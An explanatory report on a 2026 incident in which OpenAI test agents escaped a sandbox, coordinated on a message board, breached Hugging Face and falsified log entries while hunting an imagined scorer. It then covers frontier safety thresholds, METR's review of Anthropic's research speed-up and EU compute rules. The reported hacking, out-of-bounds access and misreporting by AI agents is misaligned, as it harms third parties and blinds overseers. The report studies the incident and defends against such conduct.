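On 9 July, agents took over a sandbox that a customer was renting from the cloud company Modal. The sandbox gave them easier access to the internet. Modal told Axios that the customer had left the sandbox open to anyone online and that Modal's own platform was not compromised (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)). The next day, an agent found 14 working access tokens for Hugging Face accounts in a public dataset and posted them on the board.

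Early on 11 July, the same agent found a way to make a Hugging Face server disclose internal files. Hundreds of agents dropped other projects to join in, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack. That afternoon, one of them ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server. In less than 13 hours, the agents went from controlling one worker to having administrator-level access across several groups of machines.

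OpenAI reports that agents ran code on 41 production workers, the servers that process datasets for Hugging Face's live service. The agents also obtained production credentials and downloaded four private code repositories. *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face* cites a Bloomberg report that the work took hours, while a skilled person would have needed weeks. But 700 agents working for 13 hours would total 9,100 hours, more than four years of full-time work for one person. Not all 700 were active throughout, but much of the speed probably came from running so many agents at once.

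Hugging Face's own monitoring caught the intrusion, and the company shut the agents out on 13 July. When its security team then investigated, Claude's safeguards blocked requests to analyse the logs because they contained live attack code, so the team used GLM 5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware.

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether any OpenAI data was affected. On 19 July an alert flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own research systems, where agents had gained further control and read 956 stored secrets. On 20 July OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face recognised two that it had already replaced. OpenAI publicly took responsibility on 21 July. Forlini (2026) notes in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack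 on Hugging Face* that by then OpenAI's agents had been inside another company's systems for days and OpenAI had not known for a week.

### Attacking a check that did not exist

When OpenAI first disclosed the incident, it said the agents had wanted to steal ExploitGym's solutions, according to SC Media UK's *Hugging Face ‘attacker’ revealed to be OpenAI agents that escaped testing sandbox*. Wijk and colleagues found a different motive. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task, but they did not simply submit the flags, because they had read the ExploitGym paper and expected an AI judge to reject any flag obtained the wrong way.

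OpenAI had not switched that judge on, so the agents could have submitted their flags and received full marks. They spent days trying to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the judge worked.

This is an extreme case of *reward hacking*, in which a model finds an unintended way to earn a reward without doing the task as its designers meant. This can happen in reinforcement learning because a scoring program can only reward what it detects. OpenAI found milder examples in the training of the models involved. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it gained access to the hidden original, copied it and was rewarded. Another had to publish a post with a particular time on it, but the website had no way to set the time. The agent took full control of the machine, changed the time directly and was also rewarded. OpenAI found that this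 kind of probing increased during one of the training runs behind the research model, as did the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication between agents.

To work out the agents' motives, Wijk and colleagues had AI models read the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. The models labelled 97 as wanting access to the scorer or information about it, and 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts. The scorer was the main motive for about 60 agents, and solutions or records for about 30. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully. OpenAI's August report still describes the agents as trying to steal solutions, and the sample partly supports that account.

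The agents had instructions to use only the intended flaw, with a warning that any other approach would fail. An agent with an impossible task could not comply, so the warning may have made it more likely to hide its cheating. Many agents recognised that Hugging Face was off limits. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged that the attack was outside its task, then added, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

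A few agents held back, including one that refused to take part and another that vetoed a plan to email the owner of a private dataset. But in about 1,300 transcripts, Wijk and colleagues found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. We know what they considered because they wrote down their reasoning, which newer models such as GPT-6 Astra need to do less.

### When an agent will not give up

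In Wang and colleagues' tests, Claude Opus 4.7 often decided early that a flaw was unusable and stopped. It averaged 14 minutes per task and solved seven tasks, while the older Opus 4.6 averaged 67 minutes and solved 15. Stopping is the right choice when a task is impossible, but ExploitGym gives an agent that correctly reports this the same zero as one that tries and fails.

Training a model to persist probably improves its results on hard tasks, but it also makes the model less likely to give up harmlessly when a task is impossible. OpenAI found that its models rarely gave up on ExploitGym, and that they turned to more out-of-bounds methods as time went on. Agents with larger reasoning budgets were more likely to join the message board.

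The link with task difficulty is especially strong. Of the tasks that agents discussed on the board, 93% came from the 198 that no model had solved. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up as one of the other 700. We can't tell from this how many of the 198 were impossible rather than very hard. The difference may not matter much for an agent, since in both cases it runs out of legitimate approaches long before it runs out of budget.

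Persistence gave the agents time to find a way to reach Hugging Face, but they also needed the skill to leave their test environment, a service that offered a way out, and training that had rewarded unintended solutions.

### Reach given and reach obtained

OpenAI gave each agent very little access. The agent could use its own sandbox, attack the target program in its task and fetch software from the package store. A tool survey like Stein's would probably have listed the store as a routine programming tool.

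The agents obtained far more. They reached the internet through the store and found a usable sandbox and other people's access tokens there. The tokens gave them a way to attack Hugging Face's servers, which held credentials for further systems. Getting that far required skill at turning one piece of access into another, which is close to what ExploitGym measures. A high score on such a test therefore matters even if the developer never intends to use the model for hacking, because it suggests that limits on what the model can access may not hold.

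Security lapses also helped the agents. Hugging Face users had accidentally published their tokens, Modal's customer had left a sandbox open, and OpenAI had let all its agents share one package store. The agents also found previously unknown flaws, which took skill, but the attack is weaker evidence of what they could do to a target without such lapses.

### What the agents could do together

ExploitGym, METR's time horizon and most other capability tests measure one agent at a time. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the group of agents reached milestones that even a single long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached.

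The clearest example is how agents learned about the scorer. An agent stops running when it submits its answer, so no agent, however skilled, could learn from its own submission what happens next. On the message board, agents near the end of their budgets volunteered for experiments that could reveal something about the scoring to those still running, and some risked failing their own tasks to do this. One experiment revealed part of the command that started the scorer.

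The group's projects could also outlast its members. The agent that started the board passed its notes to another with the same task and a much larger budget. The second agent assigned work to others, and some of those passed parts of it on to other agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to the second agent.

Sharing also lets one agent's rare success spread to the others. Suppose 20,000 isolated agents each have a one-in-10,000 chance of finding a way onto the internet. A test of a single agent would almost certainly record no escape. Among all 20,000, there is an 86% chance that at least one gets out, but on average only two do. If they share a message board, one success can let out every agent that reads it.

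Wang and colleagues' results were an early hint of this. No single model solved more than 157 tasks within two hours, but all the models together, including some longer runs, solved 239. The agents never communicated, so the gain came only from pooling their separate successes.

Wijk and colleagues could not determine how much of the agents' coordination helped and how much was a distraction. The agents never found a general way to fool the scorer during the period the investigators studied. They acted on mistaken theories about why their sandboxes kept resetting, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan. A direct test of how much communication adds would give two groups of agents the same tasks and budgets but let the agents in only one group communicate with each other, ideally on a network with no route out.

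### The risk in the measurement

OpenAI ran the test to make its models safer to release, but several choices that made the test informative also made it dangerous. Switching off the filters let the models show their full ability, and large budgets kept the results from underestimating it. With the filters off, safety depended mostly on the sandbox and on staff noticing if it failed. OpenAI had to rely on the sandbox before it knew how well the models could break out of one.

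Weaker elicitation is a poor solution because it would hide the ability that a developer needs to know about. A reader of Cotra's later essay on the attack asked why OpenAI had not used computers with no connection to the internet or to each other. The agents needed software packages, but a tester could load these in advance and give each agent a separate copy. This would be less convenient with tens of thousands of agents, and missing packages would make some tasks impossible by mistake too, so testers would also need to let an agent report that a task is impossible and stop.

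OpenAI has since tightened its network controls and moved high-risk work into more isolated virtual machines. It has also extended its monitoring of agents' reasoning to training and testing. It says its current monitor would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. An alert alone might not have been enough, since one had reached staff on 27 June. But OpenAI now expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false.

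### By-product or warning

OpenAI calls the incident misaligned behaviour in an outlier scenario, an unintended by-product of models trying to solve their tasks. The company stressed in *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident* (2026) that the research model was an internal prototype, never meant for release and since deactivated. It also argues that its public products have protections that the test lacked. In preliminary experiments, adding the instructions and scaffold from its coding product cut the models' tendency to compromise outside infrastructure by more than 99%. A second model that reviews risky actions would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

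These are substantial protections, but OpenAI tested them after the event, against behaviour it already knew about. A hundredfold reduction could also have left seven of the 700 attackers. They would have had much less help, but it took only one agent to find the tokens and the first way into Hugging Face's servers.

Other models besides the research model also misbehaved. An agent running GPT-5.6 Sol copied a method that others had found and ran code on a Hugging Face server. On 19 July a different internal model regained administrator control of the package store by using material that earlier agents had left behind. That model came from the same family as GPT-6 Astra, although OpenAI says its later training was different.

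Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, is much more pessimistic. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026), which gives a personal opinion and not METR's, Cotra calls the incident a major warning shot. Six months earlier, a typical reward hack involved one agent editing a test or finding an answer file. Compared with that, Cotra writes, the attack "feels like it's more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover".

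Cotra expanded the argument on 30 August after readers asked about it. Cotra argues that another jump of this size in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead agents to set up a hidden group of copies inside the AI company, and thinks frontier agents will probably be capable of this within six months. The group could then weaken the company's monitoring and draw in newer models. As the company handed more of its work to AI, the group could come to control the company's operations, and governments and armed forces might by then depend on the same systems.

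The 50% is an impression, since nobody has a way to measure how close a takeover is. One reader doubted that most of the ways AI might seize power would be available within six months, though Cotra's forecast for that period covers only the hidden group. Another suggested that "rogue agency" may be the wrong description for systems that were trying very hard to complete a task. The evidence on motive fits that suggestion, since the agents were working toward a passing score and the investigators found little sign that they were trying to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks.

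That is only partly reassuring, because two-thirds of the sampled agents also wanted shared infrastructure or credentials, since more access would be useful for almost any plan. An agent can start collecting power without valuing it for its own sake. Cotra also points out that these agents barely tried to hide from people and could easily have hidden if people had been the obstacle. The incident seems to be strong evidence that an ordinary goal can produce a large, coordinated attack, but it is much weaker evidence about whether agents would keep up a secret plan against their developer for months.

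### How far to trust the investigation

OpenAI chose which dates Wijk and colleagues could investigate and agreed on the seven questions with them. It could also remove any non-public information from their report. A commenter on the LessWrong version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, argues that the investigation was not independent in any sense. OpenAI could also have refused access next time if it disliked the result.

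Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free computing credits, and they say some of their drafting and redaction decisions were influenced by not wanting to discourage companies from inviting investigators. They stand by their conclusions and say OpenAI removed nothing important to those conclusions, except where they note otherwise in the report. OpenAI also gave them more transcripts as they asked for them. The first sets covered only about 30% of the agents' activity related to the attack, and the final set covered a little over 90% of the activity on the message board.

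The other limits are harder to fix. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and could not run the research model themselves. They did not examine OpenAI's safeguards or its response, and they saw almost nothing from before 7 July or after 13 July. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read them. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The reading agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. Wijk and colleagues could not rule out that the reading agents lied.

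Some of the records were also unreliable. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had falsified entries about their own actions while testing ways to mislead the scorer. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but more skilful ones would be harder to find. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. Since the transcripts it gave the investigators did contain falsified entries, this can be true only if those logs differ from the transcripts.

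OpenAI has not published the exact prompt it gave the agents, as Forlini points out. According to the investigators' summary, the prompt required the agents to use the intended flaw, but without the wording we can't judge how clearly it ruled out everything else. METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious to outside investigation, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. The article also says Anthropic has reported similar cases of agents escaping sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and that METR has documented dozens more incidents across the major AI companies.

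## A company threshold: Anthropic and AI that speeds up AI research

When an alert reached OpenAI's staff on 27 June 2026, they decided for themselves that the test could continue. AI companies make larger decisions like this under *frontier safety policies*, in which a company says how it will test its models for severe risks and how it will respond to the results. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that had published such a policy by December 2025.

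A typical policy starts from a threat, such as a biological attack, and defines a capability threshold, which describes what a model would have to be able to do to be dangerous in that way. The company tests its models against the threshold at set times, usually before release, with enough elicitation to avoid underestimating them. If a model reaches the threshold, the company adds stronger safeguards, some to keep thieves from copying the model and others to limit what users can get it to do. Nine of the twelve policies also set conditions for holding back a release, and eight set conditions for stopping development. Anthropic reached its verdicts on biology through a process like this.

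Faster AI research is one of the three threats that the policies cover most often, along with biological weapons and cyberattacks. It harms nobody directly, but Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) includes it because it could make every other dangerous capability arrive very quickly. If a defence takes two years to build and the pace of progress doubles, it has to cope with what would once have been four years of progress. The policy also warns that AI systems might by that point do much of the research behind a company's risk assessments, and a misaligned system could manipulate the evidence.

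| Policy | Threshold for AI research | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 (July 2026) | Models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five, or AI progress doubles and automation is plausibly a substantial cause | Ambitious security projects, logs of all critical AI development, alignment tests, risk reports with outside review |
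| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | "High" if AI self-improvement significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm; "Critical" if it creates a new kind of threat | High: safeguards before release. Critical: safeguards during development too |
| Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework 3.0 | The minimum ability in machine-learning research at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm | Security and deployment safeguards, with conditions for halting release |

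The OpenAI and Google DeepMind rows give the general definitions each company applies to every kind of risk, in the versions METR surveyed in December 2025. Both definitions are based on how much harm a capability could lead to. Anthropic defines a doubling in terms of a rate, which sounds easier to measure.

### From a skill to a rate

Anthropic's earlier version of the threshold, set in March 2025, had two levels for AI research (Anthropic, 2026). A model would reach the lower level if it could fully automate entry-level research work, and the higher one if it could dramatically accelerate the growth of AI capability. By February 2026 Anthropic was finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached the lower level. It judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not, but said that such judgments were "more subjective than we would like".

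Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy. The new threshold was based on compressing two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one. Readers pointed out that "progress" could mean AI capabilities or researchers' productivity, and in April Anthropic clarified that it meant capabilities.

The July version gives the example of a company that triples both its training compute and the efficiency of its algorithms each year, for a ninefold gain overall. Doubling the rate of progress means fitting two such years into one, for an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). Doubling researchers' productivity would usually achieve much less, because researchers are only one of the things progress depends on. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025, but this doesn't mean that its models improve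 eight times as fast.

The July version also requires progress to be twice as fast as Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI, and twice the fastest pace it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Anthropic can "observe or expect" the doubling. Automation must also plausibly be a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to further acceleration.

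Evaluators can test a skill by giving a model a task and seeing whether it succeeds. They can't test this way whether AI has doubled a company's pace of progress, because that pace also depends on the company's staff, computers and data, and it shows up only over several releases. To judge how much AI contributed, they would also have to estimate how fast Anthropic would have moved without it, and they have no identical company to compare it with.

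Including expected speed-ups solves one of these problems, because a company that waited a full year to observe a doubling would already have made two years' worth of progress. But outsiders can't show that a forecast of a speed-up is wrong until much later.

### Two risk reports and an outside reader

Anthropic's policy requires regular risk reports, and METR reviewed what two of them said about automated research. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk was very low. The report relied on a survey of how staff used the model, which had a small sample and questions that METR considered too coarse. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR agreed with the conclusion only because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests of Opus 4.6.

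In the public version of the August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

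The public sentence was defensible because 1.97 is less than two, but a reader would have taken it to mean that Anthropic was some distance from its threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold.

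### What METR saw at Anthropic

METR published that review on 5 November 2026 alongside its much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) points out that they did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models.

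METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were nearer 1.3 or 3. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning the restriction to well-specified tasks. METR is uncertain how scores on such tasks relate to broader real-world ability.

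The main public evidence is the AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say that it had made important findings about algorithmic progress and bottlenecks, but could not disclose them.

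This is a reasonable motive, because publishing the recipe for faster AI research would spread the danger that the threshold is meant to detect. But withholding the details means that readers have to trust METR for much of the conclusion. METR took no payment, though it used free tokens from Anthropic. One member of the team declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed that person's work. Partway through, Anthropic withdrew a planned check of how it divided its computing between capabilities and safety.

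### Reading a speed-up from a slope

The estimate of 1.9 is a ratio of two slopes. In its simplest form, the calculation needs a score at the start of the earlier period (C₀ at time t₀), one at the suspected change (C₁ at t₁) and one at the end (C₂ at t₂):

$$r = \frac{(C_2 - C_1)/(t_2 - t_1)}{(C_1 - C_0)/(t_1 - t_0)}$$

Suppose a company's index score rose by 24 points in the 19 months to October 2025 and by 29 points in the following 12. It rose by 1.26 points a month in the first period and 2.42 in the second, so progress became 1.9 times as fast. These figures are invented, but the ratio is about the same as METR's.

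If the models of October 2025 were really three points better than their scores, the earlier rise would be 27 points, the later one 26, and the ratio would fall to 1.5. An error in the middle score affects both slopes, making one too shallow and the other too steep. Fitting lines through many models reduces the effect of any single score, but Anthropic doesn't release models often enough to provide many scores.

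Such errors may have occurred. When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell from 1.9 to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Epoch's public index shows even less acceleration, with the leading models gaining points about 1.1 times as fast between GPT-5 and Fable 5.2 as between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5.

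Unreleased models explain some of the difference. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models, with the same pace before and after. Adding the internal models makes that explanation hard to defend, and it raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9. The comparison is fair only if the older models are also dated from when they existed inside the company. Otherwise, only the recent models are dated weeks or months earlier, which makes the later slope too steep.

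The estimated acceleration also depends on the baseline. METR compared the past year with an average over 19 months, whereas Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much. If that pace was 20% above the average, an acceleration by a factor of 1.9 becomes 1.6. METR lists an unusually slow earlier period as one reason its estimate could be too high.

Even if both slopes were estimated perfectly, Lewis's concern about the general index would still apply, because a point may not be worth the same at 130 as at 170. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 also shows how much the size of the bend depends on the analyst's choices. The public data support some acceleration at Anthropic but are too weak to distinguish 1.5 from 2.

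### How much of it came from AI

METR guesses, with substantial uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. It thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began. It is confident that training compute did not grow fast enough to be the cause. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers described "signs of life".

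Karthik Tadepalli offers a rival explanation. Companies also use computing power for *experiments*, the many smaller runs that test whether an idea works, and this is separate from the compute for training the final model. If AI lets researchers test more ideas, the company has a strong reason to buy more compute to test them on. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model from Ryan Greenblatt in which the rate of software progress depends on both:

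$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto L^{0.55} \, K^{0.45}$$

Here L is research labour, human and AI combined, and K is research compute. If both triple, progress also triples, and under the formula labour accounts for 55% of the increase and compute for 45%. If we apply that split to METR's 80%, AI labour accounts for about 44%. Tadepalli also puts AI's share below half.

This is partly a question of accounting, because the extra compute is worth buying only if AI has given researchers more to run on it. The correction would not undermine the threshold, since 44% could still be a substantial share. It matters more for policy, because if research compute drives much of the acceleration, a regulator could slow progress by limiting that compute, as Tadepalli argues. But the argument relies on growth in research compute that is inferred from Anthropic's incentives, and the company's own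 figures would be much better evidence.

The same question affects how much AI must be helping each researcher. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that the help must be far greater than the overall speed-up. For instance, doubling the pace in Anthropic's example of ninefold yearly gains means an 81-fold gain in one year. If training compute still triples each year, algorithms must become 27 times as efficient. That is three threefold improvements in the time that used to bring one, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. To allow for uncertainty, Cotra uses a range of two to three times.

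Labour is again only one input. If labour and experimental compute matter equally and compute grows no faster than before, labour has to speed up by the square of that two-to-threefold range, or four to nine times. Cotra raises this to roughly ten to allow for diminishing returns, since the easiest ideas are found first. Anthropic's staff informally report a twelvefold uplift. But if research compute grew in step with labour, as Tadepalli supposes, labour would need to speed up only two to three times, before allowing for diminishing returns. The staff's reports are therefore weak support for the tenfold figure, especially as METR has found that people struggle to give calibrated estimates of uplift.

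Cotra, who did not work on the METR study, concludes that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold and that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The extrapolation assumes that each improvement in AI speeds up research enough to outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't check the step the forecast depends on most.

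### Measuring the help directly

Experiments avoid some of these difficulties because they don't rely on a company's history. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned people to work with either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Each person had eight hours to speed up a model-training script. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. The experiment isolates the effect of a better model, but only on one task with a clear measure of success. Because everyone used one of the two models, it also doesn't show how fast people would work without AI.

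Jaffe and Sherburn's *TasteVal*, from October 2026, tests a different part of research, the choice of which experiment to run next. Claude Opus 5.5 and 24 recruited experts worked on eight open-ended problems in AI research. They designed the experiments and drew the conclusions. The same coding agent ran everyone's experiments, so differences in programming skill could not affect the result.

Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with experimental compute as the best human attempt on each task, so it needed about 43% as much compute to make the same progress. This efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. At that rate, models would have matched the best human attempts three to four months before Opus 5.5.

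The result matters for Tadepalli's formula because getting more from each experiment has the same effect as having more compute. If a whole laboratory made its experiments 2.3 times as productive, K would in effect rise by that factor and software progress would become about 1.45 times as fast. It is far from certain that a laboratory would gain this much, because the test had only eight tasks and the recruited experts lack the years of context that a company's own researchers have about their models. The test also gives the model its problem, whereas a research leader has to decide which problems deserve the compute. On METR's judgment tasks, models had only begun to reach an acceptable standard. TasteVal is strong evidence that models can choose experiments well once someone has posed the question, which is a large part of research.

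### Met on expectation

In early November, Anthropic wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before selling shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended version on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold. Anthropic based this "on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. It did so without accepting that a doubling had already happened, although METR had estimated five days earlier that one probably had.

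On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

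The delay goes beyond the safeguards that the July policy planned for this threshold, none of which was a pause, but it may achieve little. *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'*, by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, models it as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of the six weeks. One likely reason the effect is so small is that Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues, so the training run will start later but with better methods. If algorithms drive most of the acceleration, postponing a training run does not address the main cause.

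The forecast measures only lost time, though. Six weeks of security work could be worth more than three days if it fixes a vulnerability that a thief or a misaligned agent would have used. That depends on what Anthropic finishes by January.

### Who should judge

The best argument for letting a company judge its own threshold is that it has the evidence. Anthropic could see the acceleration in its unreleased models, while someone with only public scores could have concluded that little had changed. A company can also revise a definition as soon as it proves ambiguous, as Anthropic did in April. Anthropic did eventually declare that it had met a threshold that commits it to more work, although it may have done so partly for legal reasons, since misleading investors in an S-1 carries penalties.

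However, Anthropic both writes the threshold and decides whether a model has met it. It issued five versions of its policy between February and July 2026. Terms such as "expect", "plausible" and "substantially" leave it a lot of room for interpretation, and the August report shows how a true statement can make a close decision look clear. Outside review helps only as far as the company allows. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, and Anthropic could edit the summary before METR signed off on it. METR also acknowledges that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticises redactions.

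Anthropic also commits to less when it crosses the threshold than it once did. Under its earlier policy, it promised safeguards that would reduce its own risk to an acceptable level whatever its competitors did. Since February it has separated what it plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it says it cannot commit to the second list by itself. It argues that if a careful developer stops while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace. This is a serious problem, but any company in a race could make the same argument, and no company can solve the problem with its own threshold.

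Anthropic acknowledges in its policy that the industry-wide recommendations would probably work best if third parties, rather than developers themselves, decided which developers must argue that their systems are safe and whether the arguments are good enough. Access alone would not make these third parties effective. In EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Irene Solaiman of Hugging Face says that expertise and repeatable tests matter too. If the data is redacted, outsiders cannot repeat the analysis.

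Expert reviewers are also scarce. METR's study took about 27 person-weeks for one company, so giving the same attention to all twelve companies with published policies would take one person more than six years. METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*, a template for developers well behind the leaders, offers a way to ration that effort. A developer first runs general benchmarks that take little work, in areas such as mathematics and programming. It can skip the more laborious tests if its model scores below a conservative limit, such as one set below the best models of early 2024, also scores low on simple tests of biology, hacking and AI research, and has not been specially trained on biological or chemical data.

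The filter needs these extra conditions because a specialised model can be dangerous despite a low general score. With them, it suits a threshold for AI research quite well, since a model that fails ordinary programming tests is very unlikely to speed up a leading laboratory. It also leaves less room for interpretation than Anthropic's definition, because the developer publishes the limit before it sees the score. But the filter can only clear weak models. Every new model from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind would exceed the limit and need the full assessment, because a high score alone doesn't show whether a model is dangerous.

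## Thresholds in law: the EU's AI Act and US release controls

A company can't rewrite a legal threshold the way Anthropic rewrote its own several times in 2026. A legal threshold also has to be easier to check, because developers need to know in advance whether a duty applies to them, and a regulator may have to prove in court that it did. Capability scores are hard to use this way because they change with the prompt, the scaffold and the budget. Legislators have mostly relied on a cruder measure, the amount of computation used to train the model.

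The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties for general-purpose models on those with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's copy of *Article 51*, a model is in this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as ones that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It presumes that a model has them if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single calculations such as additions or multiplications. Providers of systemic-risk models must test them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents.

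### Counting the operations

A developer can estimate training compute, C, from the number of parameters, N (the adjustable numbers that make up the model), and the number of training tokens, D:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

For each token, making a prediction takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more per parameter.

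Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives both figures for Llama 3.1 405B. The model has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}$$

That is almost four times the EU threshold. To stay below it, Meta could have trained a model of the same size on no more than about 4.1 trillion tokens.

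A developer chooses both numbers before training starts, so it can do this calculation in advance. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) tell developers to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will exceed the threshold. The notice must give the estimate to two significant figures and explain the method. The guidelines favour compute because it combines model size and the amount of data in one number that is fairly easy to estimate, though they also call it "an imperfect proxy".

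A developer can contest the presumption by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, for instance with benchmark results. Its duties continue while the Commission decides. Having safeguards doesn't exempt the developer, because the Commission considers that the risks of a model with safeguards still need managing.

### Where compute and danger come apart

Developers need less and less computation to train a model of a given capability. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, which is a third of the EU threshold and less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet DeepSeek's base model beat Llama's on most of the benchmarks in the report. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, developers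 in 2026 could match a 2024 model trained with 10²⁵ operations using about 1.1 × 10²⁴.

The threshold also excludes computation at the time of use. The AI Security Institute found that models got further through simulated cyberattacks as their token budgets rose to 100 million. For a model of Llama's size, processing that many tokens takes about 8 × 10¹⁹ operations, excluding the extra computation for long contexts, or about 1/470,000 of Llama's training compute. A user can therefore get much more out of a model with so little computation that counting it toward the threshold would barely change the total.

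Adding tools to a model after training uses no training compute. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database would have had the same training FLOP count if it had never found the access token.

Narrow models also fall outside the rules, because they don't count as general-purpose. Under the guidelines, a model is normally general-purpose only if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. It must also be able to do a wide range of tasks. A model trained only to play chess or forecast the weather does not qualify, however much compute its training used. A system that could only design virus genomes would presumably not qualify either, although it could be far more dangerous than a chatbot.

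The threshold may also catch too many models. The chairs who led the drafting of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of the EU's code of practice for these models, wrote it assuming it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. They warned in 2025 that hundreds of models could pass the 10²⁵ threshold within a few years, and suggested raising it, making it easier to contest or adding measures of capability. The figure was still 10²⁵ in the version of the Act dated 27 July 2026.

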